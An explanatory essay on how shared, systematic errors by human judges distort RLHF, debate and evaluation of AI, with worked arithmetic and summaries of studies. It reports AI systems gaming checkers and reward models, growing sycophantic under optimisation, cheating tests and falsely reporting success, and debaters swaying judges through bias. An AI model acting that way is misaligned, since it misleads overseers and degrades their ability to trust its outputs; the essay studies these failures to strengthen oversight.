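# Reducing systematic rather than random human error in judging AI outputs

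## Random and systematic error in human judgments of AI

Developers of AI systems rely on people to judge outputs, for example by picking the better of two chatbot answers, scoring a summary out of ten, or checking a program for faults. The literature calls these people raters, annotators, labellers or evaluators; "judge" here covers all of them. Some of their errors are random, varying unpredictably from one judge to the next, and cancel out when a developer pools enough judgments. Pooling does not reduce systematic errors, which run in the same direction every time. An AI system trained on the judgments can learn these systematic errors and start producing outputs that fit them.

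### Where human judgments enter

Human judgments of AI are used most heavily in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), judges compare pairs of outputs, and developers fit a separate model (the reward model) to predict which output the judges will prefer. The developers then train the AI system to write things that the reward model scores highly. The judges never see most of what the system writes during training, because the reward model scores it instead. People also rate finished systems in evaluations and audit systems in use, for instance by deciding whether an action flagged by an automatic filter is really harmful. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists ways in which people in these roles could introduce a systematic error into the training signal, including through limited attention, cognitive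 biases and moral blind spots.

The agenda mainly concerns a harder case, in which the model knows more than the judge. For example, a person may be unable to tell from reading a piece of code whether it will run. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people judge such work correctly anyway, usually by reducing a hard judgment to easier ones. A judge might use an AI assistant or decide a debate between AI models.

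*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, a person reads the transcript and picks the winner, and developers train both systems to win. In one example, one system recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, which gives the judge specific claims to weigh. The hypothesis is that the best strategy is to give true and useful answers, since an honest opponent can expose a misleading one. Irving and Askell acknowledge that debate will help a judge who drops a bias once somebody points it out, but will make judgments worse if the judge enjoys hearing the bias confirmed, because the winning debater will confirm it. Debate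 would then amplify the judge's strengths or weaknesses, perhaps failing when the judge's ability is below some threshold. Later experiments with human judges have begun to test this guess.

### Random, systematic and shared error

In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein imagine teams at a shooting arcade, each sharing a rifle. One team's shots all land in the same area, away from the bull's-eye, so anyone looking at the target could predict where the next shot will land. Error in a predictable direction like this is systematic error, or bias, while unpredictable scatter is random error, or noise.

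A judge on a panel can have a consistent bias that no other judge shares. If one judge always marks long answers up by 10 points and another always marks them down by 10, each judge's error is predictable, but the errors cancel across the pair. The book *Noise* (2021), also by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, counts such individual biases as noise in the system. Hai-Jew (2023), in *Book review*, explains the book's terms. Level noise is the difference between generous and severe judges, pattern noise is a judge's peculiar reaction to particular cases, and occasion noise is the same judge deciding differently on another day.

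Shared error is the part of systematic error that the judges on a panel have in common. If every judge scores long answers 10 points too high, the panel's score is also 10 points too high. Private biases therefore become harmless noise only when the panel is varied. If twenty-five judges come from one agency and have the same training and guidelines, they may well share a habit that would vary from person to person in the general population.

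Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, express this as a measurement model. A label equals the item's true value plus an error specific to the item (everyone tends to make it), an error specific to the judge, and an error specific to the occasion. They fitted the model to 500 items on which four people had decided whether one sentence follows from another. On a log-odds scale, the item error had a standard deviation of 0.74, compared with 0.30 for the judge error and 0.22 for the occasion error. However, their "true" label was a consensus inferred from the annotations, so a mistake that all four people made would have counted as the truth.

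### The error decomposition

The arithmetic is short. Let *q* be the true quality of an output, *b* the error that all judges share on it, and *d* a judge's personal deviation, which averages zero across judges and has variance *s*². Each judge gives the rating *q* + *b* + *d*. If *n* judges deviate independently of one another, the average of their ratings has an expected squared error of

mean squared error = *b*² + *s*²/*n*

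The cross term between *b* and the deviations averages to zero, and the variance of a mean of *n* independent deviations is *s*²/*n*, so the expected squared error is *b*² + *s*²/*n*. With a single judge, this is squared bias plus squared noise. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, an interview with Nesterak, Kahneman calls this identity "completely trivial" and also extremely important.

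Suppose an answer's true quality is 50 out of 100. Every judge unknowingly adds 10 points because of its confident tone, and the judges' individual scores vary with a standard deviation of 20 points.

| Judges | Shared bias | Bias squared | Variance ÷ judges | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| 25 | 10 | 100 | 16 | 116 |
| 400 | 10 | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| 25 | 5 | 25 | 16 | 41 |

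Adding 24 judges removes most of the error. Adding another 375 removes 15 more points, but no number of judges will bring the error below 100 points. Halving the bias that the judges share removes 75 points.

Kahneman suspects that noise is often the bigger problem, and he may be right about the single underwriter or doctor he has in mind. With one judge in the example, noise makes up 400 of the 500. In AI training, however, a reward model fitted to many thousands of comparisons pools their judgments, even if only one person looks at each item. Noise is therefore often small already, and most of the remaining error is shared among the judges.

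When the purpose is to choose between answers, adding judges can make the wrong choice more likely. Suppose judges compare the confident answer, of quality 50, with a plainly worded one of quality 55, and on average score them 60 and 55. If deviations are normally distributed and independent between the two answers, a single judge prefers the worse answer 57% of the time. A panel of 25 that compares average scores prefers it 81% of the time, and a panel of 400 almost always does. Majority voting can have the same effect.

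The formula also assumes that the judges' deviations are independent. If the deviations of any two judges correlate at *r*, the second term becomes *s*² × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*). At a correlation of just 0.2, twenty-five judges leave about 93 points of variance instead of 16, and an infinite number would leave 80. AI judges appear to be far from independent. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic graders, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that nine frontier AI judges amount to about two independent votes.

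### Why training makes shared error worse

If respondents to an opinion poll share an error of 10 points, the published figure is off by 10 points. When a model is trained on human judgments, a shared error changes the model's behavior, and that change can be much larger than the error itself.

Random label errors do little harm to a learner. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained an image classifier on handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. About 11 of every 101 labels were then correct, compared with 10 by chance, yet the network still classified more than 90% of new digits correctly. The wrong labels are spread across all the digits, so their effects roughly cancel and the small, consistent effect of the correct labels remains. The network was still robust when the researchers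 skewed the wrong labels towards particular digits, but not when the most common wrong label became as common as the correct one.

In that experiment, a wrong label could depend on which digit the image showed, but not on the particular image. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) found that robustness to this kind of synthetic noise does not carry over to the mistakes of human annotators. Those mistakes correlate with the text the annotators are reading, so a model can learn them along with the task.

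The cleanest comparison of the two kinds of error comes from training with automatic checkers, where researchers can choose which errors to insert. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models to add and subtract strings of decimals, using a program that marked each answer right or wrong, and then deliberately introduced errors into the program. When it flipped a moderate number of verdicts at random, training took longer but reached about the same accuracy. When it passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to begin with that word and its true accuracy stalled, at 64.3% according to Gupta and Joshi. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker, because the model had learned to write something resembling a program and make up the program's output.

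In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the checker's initial error rate poorly predicted how training would end. A checker that passed near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at first than one that passed them on both sides, but it did more damage. For trigger phrases, the outcome depended mainly on how often the model already produced the phrase and whether the phrase tended to accompany right or wrong answers. Wrongly rejecting answers did much less harm than wrongly accepting them, since a model can learn to avoid whatever the checker wrongly rejects. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) reports a similar asymmetry for models that grade themselves. At equal noise rates, errors tied to the model's own outputs hurt far more than independent ones, and too much reward hurt more than too little.

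Random error also weakens training. A standard result for right-or-wrong grading is that random mistakes multiply the learning signal by 1 − (rate of false passes) − (rate of false rejections), so a grader that passes 20% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones leaves 60% of the signal. One model in Gupta and Joshi's survey scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, against 75.9% without noise, but another collapsed at 30%. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that some pairings of model and subject tolerate 70% corrupted labels while others degrade at 50%. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, are more skeptical that training tolerates noise, and point out that real annotation errors are often systematic.

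*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) seems to show the opposite, that random error does more harm than systematic error. Shifting ratings systematically barely changed the reward models, while random labels lowered accuracy from 0.80 with a quarter of the labels corrupted to 0.53, close to chance, with all of them corrupted. This is probably because a shift applied to every rating mostly preserves the ranking. A judge who is too generous to every answer still prefers the right one. The bias to worry about depends on a feature that only some outputs have, such as the confident tone in the worked example.

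### Optimisation pressure

Once a reward model has learned such a bias, training or selection pushes the AI system towards whatever earns the undeserved points. The harder the developer selects for high scores, the more the judges' error affects which outputs are selected. In the worked example, suppose a system writes many drafts whose true quality averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10. One draft in ten happens to have the confident tone, which is unrelated to quality but earns its usual 10 points, and the panel is so large that its noise is negligible. The tone then appears in 26% of drafts that score above 60, 44% of those above 70 and 65% of those above 80.

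Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the general case for sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes even when it is false. Under weak optimisation,

change in sycophancy ≈ *β* × Cov(agreement, reward)

where *β* is the strength of the optimisation and the covariance runs over the answers the model would have given before training. If agreeing answers get higher rewards on average than correcting ones, more pressure means more sycophancy. A rater's random slips have no covariance with agreement on average, so they drop out. A shared liking for agreement stays in.

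They then looked for this tilt toward agreeing with the user in public reward models. For each question, in which a user hinted at a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, then compared the scores. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Picking the best-scoring of *N* replies produced more sycophancy on those prompts as *N* grew and less on the rest, so optimisation also amplifies good judgment. The theory assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and the experiment starts from finished reward models, so the amplification is better established than the claim that human raters caused the tilt.

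### Errors that survive review

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to the plan to have AI agents do the research that establishes whether the next generation of AI is safe to deploy. Much of this research has no clear criteria of success, and human judgment of it is systematically flawed. Training agents on human approval of such work removes the errors that reviewers notice, but leaves the errors they miss and may even reward them. Mistakes therefore become concentrated where reviewers are least likely to catch them, even if no agent intends to deceive anyone. A reviewer with a good record on papers by human colleagues could do much worse on papers by these agents.

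Some of the mistakes will also be unfamiliar. An agent might save a test of whether a model is scheming as "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can read the file name. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this. And agents produce so much research that reviewers are tempted to hurry.

They also worry about adding up evidence. Suppose ten papers each suggest that a new model is safe. If each one independently halved the odds of danger, together they would cut the odds about a thousandfold. But if all ten rest on the same false assumption about how models work, they may barely reduce the odds. Bowkis and colleagues expect such hidden dependence to be worse when AIs do the research, since copies of similar models share weights, training data and the biases of whatever reward model trained them. Human reviewers add their own shared biases. The number of papers plays the same role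 here as *n*, the number of judges, in the error formula.

The paper argues its case without directly measuring whether errors become concentrated in reviewers' blind spots. It does cite relevant behaviour. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues concede that many such errors are still easy to catch. They also grant that human scientists make many errors and usually recover by trying again, but an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead people to deploy a dangerous system before anyone had a chance to try again. They doubt that choosing and training judges more carefully, or giving them better interfaces and structured discussion, will be enough. They see more promise in scalable oversight and in training on easier tasks in the hope that the skill carries over,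 though they think existing oversight methods lack a good way to combine correlated evidence.

### Errors about facts and disagreements about values

This all assumes that the output has a true quality, the 50 in the example. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who is on the panel, but whether a joke is offensive may. Hai-Jew notes that *Noise* restricts the error equation to judgments with a true value, and Kahneman told Nesterak that noise means "unwanted variability" and that no one wants all film reviewers to be identical. If judges disagree because they hold different values, averaging their judgments discards information the developer presumably wanted.

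Chew and colleagues give each judge a personal truth, made up of the shared interpretation of an item and that judge's stable departure from it. An error is then a label that the judge would reject on reflection. They could compare this definition with one based on consensus, because their four annotators reviewed the labels two months later without knowing whose they were. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error when labels were measured against the consensus, but lower odds than other items when labels were measured against the annotators' own later verdicts. People who had departed from the consensus on ambiguous items tended to stand by their labels. This evidence is suggestive at most, because there were only four annotators and ambiguity was itself defined from the pattern of their labels, but it shows how much of the "error" in a dataset can depend on what counts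 as the truth.

Irving and Askell observe that when people say which of two statements is better, the answer mixes fact and value, and they expect some disagreements about value to persist however long people reflect. The two parts need different targets. The target for the factual part is the truth, so an error that every judge shares is still an error. For example, a judge who prefers an answer about tax policy because it misstates the current tax rate in a direction the judge likes has made a factual error, even if the preference also expresses the judge's values. For the value part, a developer can take the views of some population as the target. The decomposition then applies again, with the population's average view in place of *q*, and a panel that leaves out part of the population has a bias that more judges of the same sort won't remove.

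## Testing whether an error is systematic

A developer can detect random error by collecting several ratings of the same item and seeing how much they vary. This doesn't reveal shared error, because judges who all make the same mistake agree with each other as much as judges who are all right. To detect shared error, the developer needs something besides the ratings, such as a set of items with known answers or an experiment that changes a feature of the output that shouldn't affect the verdict.

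### Splitting the variance

Generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing, divides the variance in a set of ratings by its sources. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies it to language models that grade language learners, where the sources include the prompt, the model and the individual run. For human judges, the simplest useful version is

variance of ratings = item + judge + judge-by-item + occasion

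The item part is large when everyone rates some outputs higher than others. The judge part reflects how much judges differ in severity, the judge-by-item part reflects individual judges' reactions to particular outputs, and the occasion part is whatever changes when the same judge rates the same output again. Kahneman and colleagues call these last three level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise.

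Estimating all four requires several judges to rate the same items, and some of them to rate some items twice. Suppose the total variance is 100. Two ratings of one item by different judges have only the item in common, so their covariance, say 40, is the item variance. Two ratings of different items by one judge have only the judge in common, so their covariance, say 15, is the judge variance. If one judge's two ratings of the same item have a covariance of 75, the judge-by-item variance is 75 − 40 − 15 = 20, and the remaining 25 is the occasion variance. Without the repeat ratings, the developer would know only that the judge-by-item and occasion variances add up to 45.

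How much of this counts as error depends on how outputs are assigned to judges. If the same judges rate every output, a severe judge lowers all the scores equally without changing the ranking, so a single judge's error variance is 45. If different judges rate different outputs, differences in severity also count as error, and the variance is 60.

People can give very different ratings when they judge the same output twice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that one person in a public preference dataset scored the same neutral answer, about whether Kanye is a good role model, at 87 and at 54. Another gave 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the prompt. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants chose between the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. Their "slightly better" verdicts were so inconsistent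 that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) showed the repeated pairs in reversed order, mixed with catch items in which both responses were identical. Reversing the order makes it harder for judges to recognise a pair, but a changed rating could then come from either the delay or the new order.

Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026), in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, decomposed ratings on a much larger scale. They used 239,521 ratings of 193,128 papers by 12,649 judges on H1 Connect, a site where specialists recommend published biomedical papers as good, very good or exceptional. Differences in severity between judges explained 26% of the variance, and differences between papers explained 18%. They then added the tags that judges attach to papers, such as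 "new finding" or "good for teaching", and let the model weight these attributes differently for each judge. In this model, judges accounted for 61% of the variance, mostly through their individual weights, while papers and journals together accounted for 7%. When they shuffled the tag profiles across papers, the share due to individual weights fell from 49% to 0.6%, so the original share was not just a product of the model's flexibility.

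The comparison of 26% with 18% is safer. Judges chose the tags themselves, so the weights may partly reflect how each judge uses a tag. By the usual measure of fit, the model explains only 42% of the variance in ratings. The average paper also had only about 1.2 ratings, and the model has no term for occasion. Still, the finding that a rating depends at least as much on the judge as on the paper held up in every version Ward and colleagues tried.

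Ward and colleagues' other conclusion, "The problem is noise, not bias", is harder to accept. They found that the gender, country and region of authors and judges explained almost none of the variation in ratings, which is good evidence against those particular biases. When they added journals to the model, the papers' share of the variation fell from 18% to 10%, while the judges' share barely moved, from 26% to 25%. They take this to mean that journals differ in quality and that judges don't favour particular journals, but the figures would look the same if every judge were equally impressed by the name *Nature*.

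### Why agreement cannot rule out bias

The item part of the variance includes everything that raises or lowers an output's rating with all judges, including any error they share. Suppose that in the worked example 10 of the 40 points of item variance come from a shared liking for a confident tone, unrelated to quality. The correlation between two judges' ratings is 40/100, or 0.40. Without this liking, the item variance would fall to 30 and the total to 90, and the correlation would drop to 0.33. Removing a shared bias can therefore make judges agree less. A bias that adds the same amount to every output's rating doesn't appear in the variance.

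*Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), on labelling data for AI in education, points out that a team of annotators can be perfectly reliable while sharing a misconception. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, divides a judge's bias into a part common to all judges, a part shared by the members of one panel, and a part specific to that judge. Averaging scores within a panel removes only the judge-specific part and the occasion noise, so a panel of similarly trained judges can give steady scores that are still biased.

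This suggests comparing panels with different backgrounds, which Narayanan (2026) did in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, using an existing dataset. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated the same 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles under the same instructions. Each panel's average score for coherence was fairly reliable (0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers), but the two averages correlated at only 0.04. The correlation was no higher than 0.07 on any of the four qualities rated. A developer who had hired only the crowdworkers would have seen consistent ratings and no sign that experts disagreed with them.

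Narayanan also found that the system that wrote the summary explained 18 to 34% of the variance in the experts' scores. It explained about 1% of the variance in the crowdworkers' scores, no more than chance would, while the source article explained 11 to 16%. The crowd ratings are therefore useless for comparing summarisers, however reliable they are. This doesn't prove that the experts were right. They rated in two rounds and saw each other's scores before the second, which may have raised their agreement. Comparing panels can expose an error only if one panel makes it and the other doesn't.

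### Scoring judges on trusted answers

With trusted answers a developer can measure error directly. The share of correct verdicts is a poor summary, though, because it mixes how well a judge can tell flawed outputs from sound ones with how readily the judge approves. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates the two. Let *H* be the hit rate, the share of flawed outputs that the judge rejects, and let *F* be the false-alarm rate, the share of sound outputs that the judge rejects. Then

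*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.9) is about 1.28. The sensitivity, *d*′, is 0 for a judge who can't tell flawed from sound. The criterion, *c*, is positive for a judge who leans towards approval and negative for one who leans towards rejection. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) proposes the same formulas for testing how well people check AI-assisted work.

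Here are two judges who each see 100 flawed and 100 sound outputs.

| Judge | Flawed outputs rejected | Sound outputs rejected | Correct verdicts | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60% | 10% | 75% | 1.53 | +0.51 |
| Strict | 90% | 40% | 75% | 1.53 | −0.51 |

The two judges are equally accurate and able, but the lenient one approves four times as many flawed outputs. The strict judge is probably the better choice for training, since Egashira and colleagues found that wrongly passing answers did much more harm than wrongly failing them. The judges' leaning also determines whether a majority vote helps. If each judge rejects less than half of the flawed outputs, a majority vote catches fewer flaws than a single judge would.

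Leaning towards approval isn't always a mistake. Signal detection theory also gives the point at which a judge should reject, expressed as how many times likelier the evidence would be if the output were flawed than if it were sound:

*β*\* = [P(sound) / P(flawed)] × [(value of a correct approval + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

If one output in ten is flawed and the stakes are equal, *β*\* is 9, and the judge should demand strong evidence before rejecting. If catching a flaw instead matters nine times as much as approving a sound output, *β*\* falls to 1. Whether a criterion is too lenient or too strict therefore depends on the rate of flaws and the stakes. For the same reason, results from a test in which half the items are flawed may not show how the same people behave at work, where flaws are rarer and they may expect fewer.

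In a small test, a judge may catch every flaw, so the hit rate is 1 and *z*(1) is infinite. The standard correction adds half a hit to the count and one item to the total, so 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21, or 0.976.

In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026), analysts were more accurate after training, and most of the gain seems to be skill. Their sensitivity rose by 0.36, while their criterion moved toward "AI-generated" by a statistically insignificant 0.12. Separating the two measures was useful because the training session contained 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, so the analysts might have become more accurate just by calling everything AI-generated.

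Both measures average over items and can miss a blind spot for one kind of flaw. With trusted answers, the developer can also check whether judges miss the *same* items. If five judges each miss a quarter of the flaws independently, about one flaw in a thousand will be missed by all five. If all five miss the same flaw as often as one time in twenty, they share a weakness, and the developer can look at the items they all missed to find out what it is.

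Trusted answers are hard to get for difficult material. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides long worked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, which experts have marked as correct or flawed. For most of the flawed solutions, the experts also recorded the error's location or nature. A developer can then check whether a judge rejected a solution for the right reason, which is a much harder test. On the medical questions, a single clinician identified the recorded error in only 34% of flawed solutions. A language model decided whether the clinician's description of the error matched the recorded one. Expert programmers scored 60% on flawed arguments about whether a program works, and 26% on arguments that reached the right verdict through bad reasoning.

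Recchia and colleagues suspect that some of these low scores reflect ambiguity in the items as much as failure by the experts. They kept only items that experts had certified as unambiguous, which left 222 of the 319 medical ones. This makes the answers more trustworthy, but the remaining items are less like the cases that cause the most trouble in practice. Much of the collection contains deliberately inserted flaws, which may not resemble the errors of a model that has learned to get past human judges. If the experts who wrote the answer key share a misconception, judges with the same misconception will score well.

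### Changing one feature that should not matter

A developer without trusted answers can still test for a particular bias by showing judges outputs that differ only in one feature, such as length or tone. If the feature has no effect, any changes in verdict should go in both directions about equally. If verdicts tend to move towards the version with the feature, the judges favour it. Averaging the shift over many judges gives an estimate of the error they share, because individual reactions in opposite directions cancel out.

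Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on debate in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They took four short detective stories with known solutions and had language models argue over each, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each side presented some facts, argued its case and rebutted the other, and neither could invent evidence. The researchers then regenerated one side's argument and rebuttal using one of four manipulations and left the other side's words unchanged. The manipulated side built its case around facts it had already stated (to exploit anchoring, the pull of the first information people receive), argued at greater length, relied on a logical fallacy, or used professional-sounding jargon. They applied each manipulation to the true side and to the false side, in two versions each, which produced 68 debates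 including four unaltered ones.

After the researchers excluded 31 people, nearly all for reading too fast, 369 participants remained, each of whom had judged one debate. They earned a bonus for picking the side that accused the real culprit. Call the side that spoke first A. Liu and colleagues set *X* to +1 if A was the manipulated side, −1 if B was, and 0 if neither was, and fitted

log-odds of choosing A = *α* + *βX*

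*α* measures how attractive A's case is without any manipulation. The sign of *X* depends on which side is manipulated, not on who is guilty, so *β* measures the pull towards the manipulated side, whether that pull makes the verdict better or worse. The estimate of *β* is 0.366 (*p* = .002). In the fitted model, participants choose A 69.3% of the time when A is manipulated and 52.0% when B is. Half of that gap, 8.6 percentage points (95% CI 2.9 to 14.2), is the average shift towards the manipulated side.

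In the raw figures, participants chose A 67% of the time when A was manipulated, 50% when B was, and 71% when neither was. So manipulating A did not raise its share above the baseline. This may well be chance, since there were only 72 people in the unaltered debates, but it means that the evidence depends on the comparison between the two manipulated groups.

None of the four manipulations had a statistically significant effect by itself. The estimates were 7.1 points for fallacies, 7.2 for jargon, 9.2 for anchoring and 11.1 for length, and the study was too small to establish whether the effects differed. The longer versions also contained an extra supporting reason, so some of the shift towards them might be a reasonable response to a fuller argument.

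Few participants could tell what had been done to the debate. In the manipulated debates, 55% reported noticing some bias, but so did 49% in the unaltered ones (a *d*′ of about 0.17). Only 30% correctly named the manipulated side, and 11% the type of manipulation. Those who named the side chose it less often than the others did (48% against 63%), but they were no better at finding the culprit (52% against 51%). Distrusting the manipulated side helps only when that side is wrong. Participants answered these questions after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had just voted against it. Familiarity with the type of bias made no difference, and more confident participants were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose the manipulated side.

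Liu and colleagues first showed the debates to six AI models and kept a manipulation only if it moved at least one of them in the intended direction and none in the other. The 8.6-point figure therefore applies to manipulations selected because they seemed likely to work, and it provides little evidence of how often ordinary debates mislead people. These manipulations are arguably the right ones to study, though, because training debaters to win would also select for whatever works.

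Participants were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, and Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order. But the true side spoke first in every debate about two of the stories and second in every debate about the other two. Among the 242 participants whose written explanations the researchers analysed, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the first pair of stories and 51% and 29% in the second. The second pair may have been harder, and with four stories there is no way to know. Running every debate in both orders would have shown whether order mattered. The main result doesn't have this problem, because the manipulations were applied equally to both sides within each story.

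### Consistent judges with large biases

A judge can give consistent answers and still be biased. AI judges make this easy to show because a researcher can ask them thousands of questions twice. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested seven ordinary language models and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. Each judge compared pairs of answers, one better than the other, then saw the pairs again with one change, such as a made-up citation, a claim that most people prefer one answer, or an emotional tone.

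Six of the eight typed models gave the same verdict more than 99.7% of the time when the researchers repeated a prompt from their set of everyday user questions. Yet every model showed bias in at least three of the twelve tests, and some in as many as eight. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

To separate bias from chance, Lukassen and colleagues take the share of verdicts that a change reverses and subtract the share that plain repetition reverses. If a fake citation reverses 12% of verdicts and repetition reverses 9%, the excess is 3 points. They call the effect a bias only when the 95% interval for the excess lies entirely above 5 points. Solar Decide had the fewest biases by this rule, but it also changed about one verdict in ten on repeated everyday questions. That noise made its intervals so wide that seven of its twelve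 tests were inconclusive, which means the test can miss a bias when a judge is noisy.

The result also depends on which answer is changed. The typed models tended to mark down an answer with a made-up citation. Adding the citation to the worse answer raised typical accuracy from 66% to 81%, while adding it to the better answer cut accuracy to 41%. A researcher who tested only the first case would have concluded that citations improve judgment. Liu and colleagues avoided this mistake by manipulating the true and false sides equally.

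A test for systematic error also needs a control. Notes saying that an assistant belonged to a particular group, such as refugees, changed a few verdicts, but a note saying "software engineer" changed about as many. The changes therefore came from adding a sentence rather than from the identity it mentioned.

### What judgments alone cannot identify

Every test that changes one feature assumes that the feature should not matter, and the verdicts can't confirm this. The citations in the experiment by Lukassen and colleagues were invented, some of them implausibly, so a judge who marked down answers that cited them may have been right to. The emotional rewrites may have made the better answers less clear, and clarity was part of why they were better. If people prefer longer answers, a developer has to decide whether they are mistaking length for quality or want more detail. More data of the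 same kind won't settle this, because behaviour alone provably cannot separate a person's biases from their preferences.

Disagreement raises the same difficulty. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI replies about mental health, and only about 27% of the variance in their ratings reflected differences between the replies. On how well the replies kept appropriate boundaries, the experts agreed less than chance would predict, meaning that a reply one expert scored high tended to get low scores from the others. The study attributes this to the experts' different clinical frameworks. A variance decomposition would count this disagreement as judge-by-item variance, but the ratings alone cannot show whether it is error or a legitimate difference in professional standards.

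This kind of test also covers only the features a researcher thinks to vary. Ward and colleagues tried gender, geography and journal prestige, and Liu and colleagues tried four rhetorical techniques. A model under optimisation pressure may exploit a feature that nobody thought to vary. Trusted answers could still reveal the resulting errors, even if nobody knows the cause, but only on tasks where someone can supply those answers.

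## Choosing and training judges

A developer who finds that judges share an error can look for people who don't make it, or train the existing judges to avoid it. Irving and Askell suggested both in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, using forecasting as their model. In the Good Judgment Project, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and continued to do so for years. These "superforecasters" used methods that other people could learn, improved with practice, and did better still in teams. Brief training in probability also improved ordinary forecasters' predictions, even a year or two later. Irving and Askell hoped that similar research would produce "superjudges", people who judge debates so well that the honest side reliably wins.

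Researchers need a filter to find superjudges. They could compare a person's verdicts with those of other judges, of experts, or of people who had more time to think. Ideally the filter would work without trusted answers, because developers mainly want superjudges for uncheckable questions. But researchers need trusted answers to learn whether a filter works, so they have to start with checkable questions and hope that the judges' skill transfers to the rest. Irving and Askell think it might, because the ability to weigh arguments may carry over between subjects even though knowledge often doesn't. They also warn that a filter can introduce its own bias.

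Superjudges would have to withstand arguments that AI systems have learned to make persuasive. An experiment with average debaters could suggest that honest debaters win, even though more practised liars would beat them.

Irving and Askell conjecture that debate amplifies the strengths of judges above some threshold of ability and the weaknesses of those below it. If so, developers don't need perfect judges, and slightly better selection or training could matter a great deal near the threshold. But Irving and Askell call this model "only intuition". There may be a wide middle range, or the threshold may vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. The threshold probably also depends on the debate format. In one of their informal trials, a layperson believed the lying debater because of a simple misunderstanding of the question, which the honest debater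 failed to correct. They fixed this in a second trial by letting a judge ask questions.

### Bias, information and noise

How much we can expect from the forecasting analogy depends on which errors the Good Judgment Project reduced. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the project's data to find out in *Bias, Information, Noise*. In their model, a forecaster's accuracy depends on bias (a tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low), information (how closely forecasts follow what will happen) and noise (variation in forecasts unrelated to what will happen).

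They illustrate the model with two tosses of a fair coin. Forecasters give the probability of two heads, which is 25% before the first toss. A forecaster who sees the first toss will say 0% after tails and 50% after heads. These forecasts vary only because the forecaster has information. A biased forecaster who also sees the first toss, but thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time, will say 0% after tails and 60% after heads. The average forecast is then 30% instead of 25%.

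A noisy forecaster sees the first toss and an unrelated coin, mistakes that coin for the second toss, and forecasts 100% if both show heads and 0% otherwise. The forecasts still average 25%, so they are unbiased. Their variance is 0.1875, of which 0.0625 is information (the covariance between forecast and outcome) and 0.125 is noise.

The table below shows each forecaster's mean squared error, known in forecasting as the Brier score. The last column shows the error when the forecasts of many people of the same type are averaged, with each noisy forecaster looking at a different, unrelated coin.

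| Forecaster | Possible forecasts | Error of one forecaster | Error of the average of many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing | 25% | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Knows the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Biased | 0% or 60% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Noisy | 0% or 100% | 0.25 | 0.125 |

A single noisy forecaster does worse than one who knows nothing. But the average of a crowd of noisy forecasters does as well as the informed forecaster, because after heads about half of them say 100% and half say 0%, which averages to about 50%. The biased forecasters all say 60% after heads, so their average is still 60%.

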